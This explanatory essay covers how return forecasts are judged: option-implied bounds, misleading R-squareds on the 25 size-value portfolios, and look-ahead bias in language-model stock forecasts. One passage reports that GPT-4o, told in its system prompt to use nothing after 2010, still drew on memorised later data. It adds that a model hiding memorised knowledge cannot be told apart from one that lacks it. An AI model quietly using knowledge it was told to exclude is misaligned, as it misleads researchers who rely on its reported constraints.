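Forecasts can also be based on option prices instead of past returns. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell at a fixed price on a later date, so options on a stock index cost more when investors expect or fear large movements. Martin (2017) showed that, under a condition on investors' attitudes to risk, the variance implied by option prices sets a lower limit on the market's expected excess return, and argued that the expected excess return is close to that limit. Chabi-Yo and Loudis (2020) derived another limit, which also uses the asymmetry of the implied returns and the likelihood of extreme ones.

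In *Estimating the Stochastic Discount Factor from Option Prices*, Shiraya, Yamakami and Yamazaki (2026) compared these limits with two forecasts of their own. They used past option prices and payoffs to estimate how much extra investors pay for a dollar received when the market does badly, then used that estimate to turn current option prices into an expected return. One forecast measures market movements on a fixed scale and the other measures them relative to current volatility. They forecast returns daily from December 2009, over horizons of 30 to 360 days, with outcomes up to February 2023.

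The table below gives the slope from regressing realised excess returns on each forecast, with its 95 per cent interval in brackets, followed by the R-squared of that regression. The last column gives the out-of-sample R-squared against the average return since 1996. For the two limits, the values in this column are derived from the scores that Shiraya and colleagues report for their own forecasts against each benchmark.

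| Forecast | Slope, 30 days | Slope, 360 days | R-squared of the line, 360 days | Out-of-sample R-squared, 360 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin's limit | 3.90 (2.61 to 5.18) | 3.01 (1.72 to 4.29) | 25.6% | −3.9% |
| Chabi-Yo and Loudis's limit | 3.10 (2.10 to 4.09) | 1.76 (0.98 to 2.54) | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Fixed scale | −0.06 (−2.51 to 2.39) | 0.98 (−2.37 to 4.34) | 1.9% | 17.9% |
| Scaled by volatility | 2.22 (−0.05 to 4.50) | 3.23 (1.03 to 5.44) | 20.3% | 22.6% |

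When Martin's lower limit was higher, later returns tended to be higher too, by about three or four times the increase in the limit. This is consistent with its being a lower limit, but is evidence against treating it as a close estimate of the expected return. For the fixed-scale forecast at 30 days, the interval for the slope includes 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, so the forecast could be worthless, be calibrated or vary much too little. Shiraya and colleagues say that it has virtually no predictive content, but a slope measured this imprecisely cannot establish that. At 360 days the slope is 0.98, which is close to the ideal value of 1, but this estimate is just as uninformative.

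The narrower intervals are also somewhat suspect. The 360-day figures are based on only about twelve non-overlapping years, one of which includes the crash of early 2020, when the option-based limits jumped and the market then recovered. That episode probably raised the slopes, but measuring by how much would require re-estimating them without it. Stambaugh's bias also raises the slopes, because option prices rise when the market falls. If the 30-day forecast had a persistence of 0.8 and monthly shocks of 0.2 per cent, with a correlation of −0.7 with market shocks of 4.5 per cent, the bias over 150 months would be about 0.4, which is too small to explain a slope of 3.90.

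The last two columns differ so much because the R-squared of the line is unaffected by errors in the forecasts' level and scale. Martin's limit has the highest R-squared of the line but the lowest out-of-sample R-squared, because its forecasts were too low. The fixed-scale forecast accounts for only 1.9 per cent of the variance of returns even after the best possible correction to its level and scale, but its out-of-sample R-squared against the historical average is 17.9 per cent.

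Most of that 17.9 per cent must come from the level of the forecasts. The fixed-scale forecast's squared error was 82.1 per cent of the historical average's, and it cannot be less than 98.1 per cent of the variance of returns. The variance was therefore at most 83.7 per cent of the historical average's squared error, so predicting the test period's average return every day would have scored at least 16.3 per cent. Nobody knew that average in advance, but any forecast that was steadily higher than the historical average would have done well in these years.

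A form of look-ahead also makes the volatility-scaled forecast's score of 22.6 per cent less reliable. Shiraya and colleagues tried versions with polynomials of order two to six, and kept order four for the rest of the study because it performed best in the test period. At 360 days, orders two, five and six scored 3.4, 10.4 and 11.4 per cent, and order three failed completely.

They assess significance with the Clark-West method, which was designed for a benchmark that is a special case of the larger model. Neither the historical average nor the option-based limits are special cases of their model. A significant result then shows that returns tended to exceed the benchmark when the new forecast did, which can happen because the new forecast was usually higher and the market kept rising. Between December 2013 and December 2017, the volatility-scaled forecast was above both limits most of the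 time and beat them significantly at every horizon. From December 2017 onwards, it did worse than Chabi-Yo and Loudis's limit at every horizon except 360 days, where it was ahead by 0.4 per cent.

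## Twenty-five size and value portfolios: R-squared for average returns

Shiraya and colleagues forecast the return on one market over the coming month or year. Many economists instead want to explain why some kinds of stock have earned more than others over several decades. They use pricing models, in which an asset's average return depends on its beta on one or more factors, such as the stock market or household consumption. Beta measures how strongly the asset's return moves with the factor.

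The usual test has two steps. The researcher first estimates each asset's betas from its monthly returns, then runs a single regression across assets:

average return = intercept + slope × beta + pricing error

With several factors, each has its own beta and slope. The R-squared for average returns is one minus the ratio of the sum of squared pricing errors to the sum of squared differences between the assets' average returns and their overall mean.

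Economists prefer the R-squared for average returns to the average cross-sectional R-squared. Kan, Robotti and Shanken (2013) point out in *Pricing Model Performance and the Two-Pass Cross-Sectional Regression Methodology* that the average cross-sectional R-squared can be high even when a beta earns nothing on average. Averaging the returns before fitting the line solves this problem because the good and bad months cancel. But it leaves only one regression, with one point per asset, so the choice of assets matters a great deal.

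### Why the 25 portfolios move together

The most common choice is a set of 25 portfolios designed by Eugene Fama and Kenneth French. Fama and French sort stocks into five groups by market value and five by book-to-market ratio, and form a portfolio from each combination. Small companies and value companies (those with high book-to-market ratios) have historically earned more than their market betas can explain, and these portfolios display both patterns.

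Fama and French also proposed three factors: the market's return, the return on small companies minus that on large ones, and the return on value companies minus that on companies with low book-to-market ratios. Lewellen, Nagel and Shanken report in *A Skeptical Appraisal of Asset-Pricing Tests* (2006; journal version 2010) that these factors account for more than 92 per cent of the portfolios' movements through time and more than 75 per cent of the differences in their average returns.

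One reason is diversification. If each stock's company-specific movements have a standard deviation of 12 per cent a month, those of a portfolio of 150 equal holdings have a standard deviation of only about 1 per cent. The other reason is that Fama and French sorted stocks into the portfolios by the same characteristics they used to build the factors. Industry portfolios are also diversified, but in *Growing the Efficient Frontier on Panel Trees* (2025), a five-factor version of the model accounts for only 60 per cent of their movements, compared with 92 per cent for the 25 portfolios.

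### Why almost any factor seems to work

Suppose a single factor drives three portfolios, which have betas of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on it and average returns of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 per cent a month. A researcher tries to explain these returns with growth in umbrella sales, which has a correlation of only 0.1 with the true factor and is unrelated to anything else that moves the portfolios. If the standard deviation is 3 per cent for the true factor and 1 per cent for sales growth, each portfolio's beta on sales growth is 0.1 × 3 / 1 = 0.3 times its beta on the true factor. The new betas of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45 are exactly proportional to average returns, so the R-squared is 1, although sales growth accounts for only 1 per cent of the true factor's variance.

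Lewellen, Nagel and Shanken prove that the same thing happens with several factors if the proposed model has as many factors as the true one and is related to returns only through the true factors. The second condition is easy to meet here because the true factors explain nearly all of the portfolios' movements.

If a researcher proposes J factors when K factors drive returns, the expected R-squared is J/K. We can rewrite the K true factors so that the portfolios' betas on them are uncorrelated and equally dispersed. If we don't know which of these factors has the largest premium, we should expect each to explain 1/K of the variation in average returns. The J proposed factors reproduce J independent combinations of the betas, so they explain J/K of the variation on average. With three true factors, the expected R-squared is 0.33 for one proposed factor and 0.67 for two.

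Individual results vary widely around that average. When three factors drive returns, under the normal distribution used in the proof, half of all single factors would have an R-squared below 0.25, and one in ten would have an R-squared above 0.81.

### Factors made from random numbers

Lewellen and colleagues checked the argument with artificial factors. They treated the portfolios' average returns and covariances for 1963–2004 as the true values, so sampling error could not affect the results. The table shows the median R-squared from 5,000 draws.

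| Artificial factors | One factor | Three factors | Five factors | Three factors, with 30 industry portfolios added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random betas that follow the portfolios' common movements | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Random long-short portfolios | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Random long-short portfolios that earn about zero | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

The factors in the last row earn nothing, so their slopes should be zero and they should explain none of the differences in average returns. Three of them still reach a median R-squared of 0.51, because the regression uses whatever slopes fit best.

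In practice, researchers also have to estimate betas and average returns from a limited history. To measure how this affects R-squared, Lewellen and colleagues constructed factors with a true R-squared of zero, added noise to them, and repeatedly resampled the quarterly data. In 5 per cent of samples, the adjusted R-squared was above 44 per cent with one factor, 62 per cent with three and 69 per cent with five. A published model's adjusted R-squared would have to exceed the figure for its number of factors to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

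With three or five factors, the results were almost the same whether the true R-squared was zero or as high as 70 or 80 per cent. For example, a five-factor model's sample R-squared must be above 73 per cent to rule out a true value of 30 per cent or less. If the true value were 80 per cent, the sample R-squared would exceed 73 per cent only about a quarter of the time.

### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to add portfolios that depend less on the same few factors, such as industry portfolios, and require the model to explain all the portfolios together. Lewellen and colleagues did this for five recently published models and the Fama-French model. The figures are adjusted R-squareds, in per cent.

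| What the model uses | 25 portfolios | With 30 industry portfolios added |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption, adjusted for its ratio to wealth | 58 | 0 |
| Consumption, adjusted for housing collateral | 57 | 9 |
| The market, adjusted for labour income | 41 | 3 |
| Growth in three kinds of investment | 80 | 42 |
| The market, durable and non-durable consumption | 18 | 3 |
| Fama and French's three factors | 78 | 31 |

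Part of the fall in R-squared comes from chance variation in average returns, which even a perfect model could not explain. If the gap between an industry's return and the market's has a standard deviation of 6 per cent a quarter, the average gap over 42 years still has a standard error of nearly half a percentage point a quarter. But the fall does show how much the original R-squared values depended on the choice of portfolios.

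Some recent studies choose portfolios at random. Shin (2026), in *Which Portfolios?*, formed them from American stocks, compared six models by their pricing errors, and found that the rebalancing rule can change which model looks best. Fama and French's five- and six-factor models generally did well when the portfolios were left alone for a year, but their three-factor model usually had the smallest errors when Shin restored the original weights every day. A rival five-factor model, q5, had comparatively large errors, especially with daily rebalancing. *The Co-Pricing Factor Zoo* (2026) evaluates a model of stock and bond returns on a million randomly sampled sets of portfolios.

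Another remedy is to check the size of the slopes and the intercept. The slope on umbrella sales is 0.4 ÷ 0.3, or 1.33 per cent a month. If the proposed factor were a portfolio with the same weak correlation, its slope should equal its average return, which would be only 0.013 per cent. The slope on umbrella sales is therefore a hundred times too large, although the R-squared is perfect. The intercept should be close to the Treasury bill rate, since it is the return on an asset with no exposure to any factor. In the models above, it was between 7.8 and 14.3 percentage points a year higher than that rate.

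Lewellen and colleagues also recommend reporting the R-squared from generalised least squares (GLS), which gives more weight to pricing errors that an investor could exploit at low risk. Suppose two portfolios move almost identically, but one earns 0.1 per cent a month more and the model can't explain why. Ordinary least squares treats this as a small error. But if the difference between their returns has a monthly standard deviation of 0.5 per cent, buying the higher-earning portfolio and shorting the other has a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 0.7, so GLS penalises the error heavily. The five published models had an average GLS R-squared of 0.10 on the 25 portfolios and 0.04 on the larger set.

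The last remedy is to report a confidence interval for the R-squared. In one simulation, a sample R-squared of 0.50 for a single factor was compatible with any true value from 0.25 to 1. For the five published models, the 95 per cent intervals had an average width of 0.69, and one ran from 0 to 1.

### Comparing two models

Separate intervals for two models' R-squareds are not enough to tell which model is better, because both models are estimated from the same returns and their errors are related. Kan and colleagues worked out how the difference between two R-squareds varies from sample to sample.

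Usually both models are imperfect and their errors differ. The estimated difference in R-squared is then approximately normally distributed in a long sample, and a researcher can divide it by its standard error as usual. The distribution is different if both models are perfect, or if the factors they do not share are irrelevant.

Comparing two models also works differently when one contains all the other's factors. The larger model then has a higher true R-squared only if the extra factors have non-zero slopes in a regression that uses each factor's covariance with returns instead of jointly estimated betas. Choosing covariances over betas can reverse the conclusion about a factor. In the Fama-French model, the value factor's t-statistic was 3.42 with joint betas, but the factor was not significant with covariances. The size factor's t-statistic rose from 1.19 with joint betas to 2.79 with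 covariances.

Kan and colleagues compared eight models on the 25 portfolios plus five industry portfolios, using monthly data from 1959 to 2007. The R-squared of one model, which combines the market with interest rates and the dividend yield, was 65 percentage points higher than that of a model with market beta alone, but even this difference was not quite significant at the 5 per cent level. The Fama-French model's R-squared was 27 points higher than that of a model based on three-year consumption growth, a difference with a p-value of 0.226. In simulations with 600 months of data and true R-squareds of 0.75 and 0.55, the test detected the difference only 15 per cent of the time.

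Testing whether each model is perfect is no substitute for comparing the models with each other. The Fama-French model had an R-squared of 74.7 per cent, but both of Kan and colleagues' tests rejected it at the 1 per cent level. A model with labour income had an R-squared of only 54.8 per cent, yet one of the two tests did not reject it even at the 10 per cent level. The labour income model's R-squared was less precisely estimated, which made its faults harder to detect.

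*Model Comparison with Sharpe Ratios* ranks models by the highest squared Sharpe ratio an investor could get by combining each model's factors, instead of by R-squared. If the factors are portfolios, this ranking does not depend on which other portfolios a researcher chooses to explain.

### An R-squared of 97 per cent

Some studies leave out the intercept and calculate R-squared relative to the sum of squared average returns, rather than squared differences from their mean. R-squared then also reflects how well the model matches the general level of returns, as out-of-sample R-squared does when the benchmark forecast is zero. If 25 portfolios have average excess returns of 0.7 per cent a month with a standard deviation of 0.2 per cent, predicting 0.7 for all of them gives an R-squared of 92 per cent. In Kan and colleagues' data, the model with market beta alone had an R-squared of at most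 about 12 per cent with an intercept and 86 per cent without one.

*Growing the Efficient Frontier on Panel Trees* calculates R-squared without an intercept for its machine-learned model. An algorithm splits stocks into ten groups by characteristics such as earnings surprises and trading volume. It chooses each split to raise the best Sharpe ratio available from the groups, then combines the groups into a factor. Further sets of splits, called trees, add more factors. For 1981–2020, a model with five of these factors had an R-squared of 98.6 per cent on the 25 portfolios. Four existing five-factor models had about 97 per cent, so the test hardly distinguished between the five models.

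On the first tree's ten groups, the existing models had R-squareds of only 34 to 74 per cent, while the tree's own factor had one of 98.3 per cent. The groups are clearly harder to explain, since their average returns range from −1.1 to 2.5 per cent a month. But a high R-squared for the tree's own factor is nearly guaranteed, because the factor is close to the combination of the groups that has the highest Sharpe ratio in that sample, and betas on that combination always line up with the groups' average returns in the same sample. Searching forty years of data for such groups also exaggerates the differences between them. When the algorithm used only 1981–2000, the first factor's Sharpe ratio was 7.13 in those years and 3.23 in the next twenty.

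### Matching averages without forecasting any month

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Structure of the Factor Zoo*, applied the statistic to actual forecasts. They used a neural network to forecast individual stocks' monthly returns for 1987–2023, using only earlier data, and then regressed each stock's average return on its average forecast. The slope was 1.136, with a standard error of about 0.25, which is consistent with a slope of one. Adding the forecasts to a regression on six conventional betas raised the adjusted R-squared from 0.5 to 8.3 per cent. Both values are low partly because chance affects a single stock's average return much more than a portfolio's.

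Even a perfect fit would not show that the network can forecast next month's returns, because averaging discards the order of the months. The following example uses two invented stocks, with all figures in per cent.

| | Stock A: forecast | Stock A: return | Stock B: forecast | Stock B: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 5 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Second month | −1 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| *Average* | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

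The average forecasts equal the average returns, but in both months the stocks with higher forecasts had lower returns. Liu, Wang and colleagues' value-weighted long-short portfolio is better evidence that their network can forecast. They rebuilt the portfolio every month from the latest forecasts, and it earned 20.2 per cent a year.

Most tests of pricing models involve no forecasts, because they estimate the betas and slopes from the same decades as the average returns. Liu (2021), in *Deep Learning for Conditional Asset Pricing Models*, cites Simin's finding that standard pricing models predict returns poorly, and therefore judges a new model by how well it predicts returns one month ahead.

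A model can explain average returns well and still predict monthly returns poorly, because differences in average returns are small compared with monthly movements. Suppose the standard deviation across the 25 portfolios is 0.2 per cent for true average returns and 2 per cent for returns in a typical month. Using each portfolio's true average as its forecast would give an R-squared of 1 for average returns, but would reduce the squared error of monthly forecasts by only about 1 per cent compared with the null forecast.

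## Language models and hindsight: when a good test score is false

The slope and R-squared are evidence of forecasting ability only if every forecast uses information that was available at its date. A portfolio's average return over forty years, used as a forecast for each month in that period, fails this condition because nobody knew the average until the forty years were over. Its slope and R-squared are still calculated in the same way as those of a forecast that meets the condition. Using later information is called look-ahead, and the route by which it gets into a forecast is often called a leak.

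Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, describe a leaky forecast as an honest one plus a fraction of the surprise, the part of the return that nobody could have predicted. The fraction can be tiny. Suppose monthly returns have a variance of 100 across stocks, of which 1 is predictable and 99 is surprise. An honest forecaster estimates the predictable part with an error whose variance is also 1, so the forecasts have a slope of 0.5 and an R-squared of 0.5 per cent. If 1 per cent of each stock's surprise leaks into its forecast, the slope becomes

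(1 + 0.01 × 99) ÷ (1 + 1 + 0.01² × 99) = 1.99 ÷ 2.01 = 0.99

and the R-squared rises to 2 per cent. The forecasts now look almost perfectly calibrated and about four times as informative. The residuals don't give the leak away either, because least squares always makes them uncorrelated with the forecasts.

### ChatGPT reads the headlines

Language models are especially prone to leaks because they learn from huge amounts of text, including articles about how share prices later moved. StockGPT's training data stopped in 2000, so its tests on later returns avoided the problem. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) took the same precaution in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, an early study that many others have copied. They used a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in September 2021 and gave it 134,129 headlines from October 2021 to December 2023. They asked whether each headline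 was good or bad for the company's share price, and scored the answer 1, 0 or −1.

The predictive slope was 0.173 (t-statistic 7.1), so shares with good news earned about 0.35 percentage points more over the next trading day than shares with bad news. The scores are not percentages, so the slope need not be one. It was 0.69 for the smallest companies and 0.10 for the rest. A long-short portfolio based on overnight news earned 0.38 per cent a day, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.28, but a trading cost of 0.20 per cent for each purchase and resale made it unprofitable.

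The Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022 and 2.33 in 2023. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that the spread of language models among investors may have caused this, but most of the fall came before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The fall could also be due to chance, since a yearly Sharpe ratio estimated from one quarter has a standard error of about 2.

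Twenty-seven months is a short test, and it's tempting to extend it by giving the model older headlines.

### What GPT-4o remembers

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, for past share prices and economic statistics. In most tests they gave it only the name of the series and a date.

| Question | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
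|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 daily close, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Direction of the daily change implied by the answer | 80.6% right | 45.7% right |
| S&P 500 close, given the previous two closes, average error | 0.50% | 0.64% |
| Direction implied by the answer, given the same closes | 80.8% right | 54.4% right |
| Unemployment rate, average error in percentage points | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Exact date of a set of *Wall Street Journal* front-page headlines | 47.0% right | 7.9% right |

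When the model had the previous two closes, its average error was almost the same before and after the cutoff, because yesterday's close is already a good guide to today's. The leak shows up only in the direction of the change, which the model predicted correctly 80.8 per cent of the time before the cutoff and little more than half the time after it.

GPT-4o's recall of share prices was most accurate for large companies. For 2014–23, the month-end prices it gave for the largest fifth of companies were wrong by 3.2 per cent on average and implied the right direction of price change 79.5 per cent of the time. For the smallest fifth, the average error was 15.2 per cent and the direction was right less than half the time. Forecasts made without hindsight have tended to work better among small companies, so a historical test in which a language model does unusually well with large ones is suspect.

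Telling a model to ignore later information does not reliably prevent hindsight. Lopez-Lira and colleagues used the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a question, to tell GPT-4o to use nothing after 2010. The model correctly classified 97.6 per cent of quarters up to 2010, and 98.0 per cent of later ones, by whether economic growth exceeded 2.5 per cent. When they repeated the instruction in the question itself, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and answered 69 per cent of the rest correctly. That looks more like compliance, but a model that withholds memorised information would produce the same answers as one that cannot use it.

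### Hiding the company's name

If memory depends on recognising the company, removing its name should reduce memory's effect on the forecasts. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, replaced the names or products in 180,237 of 181,908 headlines from Thomson Reuters and in 100,401 of 129,431 headlines collected from websites. According to Lopez-Lira and colleagues' summary, the altered headlines gave better forecasts than the originals during the training period. Distraction from general knowledge about the companies seems to have worsened the forecasts more than memory improved them. Because the comparison measures both effects together, it cannot show that memory had no effect.

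A name also carries information that an investor could properly have used, since a $50 million contract matters more to a small company than to Apple. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) regressed returns on two scores for the same news, one from the original headlines and one from headlines without names. The coefficient was 0.315 for the original headlines and 0.135 for the anonymized ones, so the originals contained a good deal of information that the anonymized versions lacked. If the headlines date from the model's training years, though, some of that extra information could come from the model's memory.

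The model may also work out which company a text is about. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, in 66 per cent of calls by large companies and in 31 per cent of calls by small ones. Single headlines give fewer clues, and GPT-4o named the right company for 7.5 per cent of altered headlines about the largest tenth of companies. Lopez-Lira and colleagues compare this with the 1.4 per cent expected from random guesses, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have been right 7.0 per cent of the time.

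### A separate measure of memory

Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that a model's forecasts for its training period give no information about what it could have forecast without its later knowledge. Their proof assumes nothing about how memory affects the answers. Gao and colleagues make progress by assuming that a leak should be worse where the model remembers more.

They used Meta's Llama 3.3, whose training data runs up to December 2023. They gave the model a company's name and a date, without any news, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down. The model could also answer "unknown". They measured recall, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the sum of the probabilities the model gave to "up" and "down". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares soared after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of 99.99 per cent. Average recall was about 0.88 in 2020 and practically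 zero in 2024.

Gao and colleagues then scored 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012–23 in the same way as Lopez-Lira and Tang, and estimated

next-day return = φ × score + η × recall + δ × (score × recall) + company and date effects + residual

The slope on the score is φ when recall is zero and φ + δ when recall is one. The estimates were 0.141 and 0.303, and the difference, δ, was 0.162 with a t-statistic of 3.64. Without the recall terms, the slope was 0.21, so at face value memory accounts for about a third of that slope.

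The steeper slope in high-recall cases may instead reflect volatility. Recall was highest in 2020, when share prices were unusually volatile, and any news moves prices further at such times. The slope would then be steeper even if the model remembered nothing, and the regression does not control for volatility. A second result is better evidence of memory. When the model was given no headline, the direction it recalled predicted returns with a t-statistic of 3.53, and did so only in the half of cases where recall was higher. Llama 3.3 clearly remembers some outcomes, but it is less certain how much they influence its reading of headlines.

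In 2024, after the training cutoff, the slope was 0.436, with a t-statistic of 6.47. This was twice the slope for the training years, so memory cannot explain all of the headline scores' predictive power. Gao and colleagues also note that δ was no longer significant in 2024, as the memory explanation predicts. This is weak evidence, because recall never exceeded 0.0001 that year and the regression had almost no variation from which to estimate δ. The method can also miss memories that the model recalls when given a headline but not when given only a date.

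### The short period after the cutoff

Outcomes after the training cutoff cannot be in the training data, but there are few of them. Suppose a model gets the direction of 55 per cent of returns right in old data, but would get only 51 per cent right without memory. With 100 forecasts after the cutoff, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a result of 51 per cent would be consistent with both figures. Detecting the difference four times out of five takes about 1,200 independent forecasts, and many more if the stocks move together. By the time enough months have passed, most investors will be using a newer model with a later cutoff. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore object to studies that rely on the training years and add a few later months as a check.

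Recording the forecasts before the outcomes exist is safer still. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) collected ChatGPT's forecasts of American inflation in real time and found them largely inaccurate and out of date. But forecasts from prompts that simulated past dates were about as accurate as standard benchmarks.

### Models that have read nothing later

For a longer test, researchers can train a separate model for each year on text published by then. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) did this for 1999 to 2024 in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*. They used the previous year's model to convert each company's headlines into a list of numbers, then forecast returns from those numbers with a regression fitted to earlier months. From 2008 to July 2023, the long-short portfolio based on these forecasts had a Sharpe ratio of 4.80. The same procedure with Llama 3.1,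 which was trained on text up to December 2023, gave 4.90. The difference is not statistically significant, so look-ahead seems to have mattered little here.

Asking a model direct questions may leak more hindsight than that procedure, in which a remembered outcome helps only if it affects the numbers in a way that the regression could have learned from earlier months. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) therefore built chronologically consistent models that can answer questions, and asked them whether headlines were favourable. Trading on the answers gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.95 for 2007–23, compared with 1.53 for Qwen-1.5-1.8B and 1.76 for Llama-3.2-3B, two ordinary models.

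He et al. conclude that at least 54 to 62 per cent of the predictability remains without leaks. They call this a lower bound because their model is smaller and was trained on far less text, which must explain some of the gap. The reasoning is sound, but the percentages are rough. Over sixteen and a half years, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.25, so the true value could easily be 0.7 or 1.2 instead of 0.95. Llama-3.2-1B, which was also trained on later text, had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.38. Differences in ability are evidently large and could explain most or all of the gap.

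These models were also trained on much less text than Qwen, which was trained on about 31 times as much. Some later knowledge may have leaked into their training data, because some scanned documents carry the wrong date. He and colleagues also relied on GPT-4.1 to remove training conversations that contained knowledge from after 1999, and it may have missed some. They found no sign of a leak when they asked the models to name future presidents and major events, as none of the answers was right.

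### Predictors that nobody had listed yet

A model trained without any future returns can still benefit from hindsight if a researcher chose its inputs, as with Lewellen's characteristics and the 94 characteristics that Gu, Kelly and Xiu used in their neural networks.

In *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals*, Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025) avoided that selection by combining items from company accounts in every way that a set of simple formulas allowed. This produced more than 18,000 signals that an investor could have listed at the time, most of them probably useless. They trained boosted trees on all the signals and tested the forecasts on 1987–2019. The table compares the Sharpe ratios of their long-short portfolios with those of Gu and colleagues.

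| Predictors and method | Equally weighted | Value-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 accounting signals, boosted trees | 1.02 | 0.30 |
| The same signals, ranked by past success | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Gu and colleagues' predictors, boosted trees | 1.73 | 0.81 |

The equally weighted return fell from 2.14 to 0.95 per cent a month. Li and colleagues' programming was not at fault, because the same methods earned more than 3.5 per cent a month with published predictors.

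Hindsight is only part of the reason for the gap. Gu and colleagues' predictors include recent returns and volatility, which the 18,000 accounting signals leave out. Boosted trees also seem to have performed poorly with so many inputs, since a much simpler method did better with the same ones. For that method, Li and colleagues built a long-short portfolio from each signal and ranked the signals every year by the t-statistics of their past alphas. They bought the portfolios of the top tenth and sold those of the bottom tenth. With value weights, this method beat even the boosted trees that used published predictors.

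The simple ranking uses only past data, but Li and colleagues chose it with some hindsight. They added it at a referee's suggestion and followed a 2017 study by Yan and Zheng that had already reported large gains from learning from such signals. An investor in 1987 would have had to pick this method from many others without knowing it would work.

### The best of a hundred useless forecasts

Testing many forecasts and reporting only the best gives a false score even if none of the forecasts uses hindsight. Suppose a researcher tests 100 useless, unrelated forecasts at the 5 per cent level, two-sided. On average five will pass, about half of them with a negative slope. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. To keep the chance of any false success at 5 per cent, the researcher must test each forecast at the 0.05 per cent level, which requires a t-statistic of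 about 3.5 instead of 2.

Nikolopoulos approximates the largest absolute t-statistic among K useless forecasts as √(2 ln 2K). For 100 forecasts this gives 3.26, somewhat above the true average of about 2.75. For 10,000 forecasts, the true average is about 4.0. A t-statistic of 3 is therefore good evidence for a forecast that someone specified in advance, but almost no evidence for the best of several thousand.

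The forecasts in a search are usually correlated, so the search is effectively smaller than the number of forecasts tried, K. Nikolopoulos measures its effective size as K² divided by the sum of the squared correlations between the test results. With 100 forecasts and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the effective size is 3.9. He warns that the measure does not suit every pattern of correlation, and here it is much too small. The largest of four independent t-statistics averages about 1.5, but the largest of these 100 averages about 2.3, so correcting for only four tests would be far too lenient.

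His audit also compares the winning forecast's absolute t-statistic during the search with its absolute t-statistic on later data. For the best of 100 useless, unrelated forecasts, the two would average about 2.75 and 0.8, a gap of nearly 2. Ignoring the signs is a weakness, because a forecast whose t-statistic goes from +3 to −3 shows no gap.

The audit's tests on artificial prices catch faults in the research procedure. They would probably not detect a language model's memory of what real prices did, because its training text contains nothing about the artificial ones. A test on data from after the training cutoff guards against that separate fault.

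### Forecasts that rediscover a known risk

A forecast can be free of hindsight, survive a correction for many tests, and still contain nothing new. Nikolopoulos's audit therefore checks whether forecasts merely reproduce rewards for known risks. It regresses the returns of the portfolio built from the forecasts on the returns of established factors, such as Fama and French's value factor. The average return that the factors don't explain is the portfolio's alpha. If the portfolio earned 0.6 per cent a month and its only exposure was a beta of 1.2 on a factor that earned 0.5 per cent, its alpha would be 0.6 − 1.2 × 0.5, or zero. An investor could have earned the same return from the factor without the forecasts. Nikolopoulos reports that machine-learning models can produce statistically significant returns whose alpha is zero.

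The predictive slope of such a forecast is real, and someone who did not already hold the factor could profit from it, but the forecaster has not found anything new. Whether a forecast counts as new also depends on the date of the test. A forecaster who favoured value companies before anyone published the pattern would have an alpha near zero today, although the idea was new at the time.

### Missing companies and rewritten accounts

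Ordinary databases can also leak information about the future. The best-known example is survivorship bias, which arises when a database leaves out companies that failed or left the exchange. Suppose 100 risky companies and 100 safe ones are trading at the start of a year. Twenty of the risky companies fail and lose all their value, the other 80 gain 20 per cent, and every safe company gains 8 per cent. A forecaster had predicted returns of 12 per cent for the risky companies and zero for the safe ones.

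| | Forecast | Return, all companies | Return, survivors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky companies | 12% | −4% | 20% |
| Safe companies | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| *Predictive slope* | | −1 | 1 |

When the failed companies are missing from the data, a forecast that pointed in the wrong direction appears perfectly calibrated. The fix is to start from the list of companies that traded on each date and include the final return of any that disappeared.

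Revised figures cause a subtler leak. If a company reports a profit in March and corrects it to a loss in November, a database that keeps only the latest version will list the loss under March. A model tested on that database will seem to have predicted the fall in the share price that followed the correction. Waiting six months before using the accounts, as Gu and colleagues did, does not help if the correction came later. The researcher needs the figures the company first published. Economic statistics are also revised, so Lopez-Lira and colleagues used the first published estimates of growth and inflation when they tested GPT-4o's memory.

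Even when the figures are correct, the way a researcher prepares them can leak future information into a test. Nikolopoulos gives the example of scaling a predictor by its average and standard deviation over the whole sample. Someone who calls the 1995 dividend yield high relative to its 1960–2020 average is using 25 years of data that did not yet exist. Choosing a model's settings on randomly selected months has a similar effect, because the model trains on months that come after the ones it forecasts.

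A lagged-forecast test can detect a revision that affects the share price within days, but not survivorship bias, because a company that survives to the end of the sample has survived every month of it.
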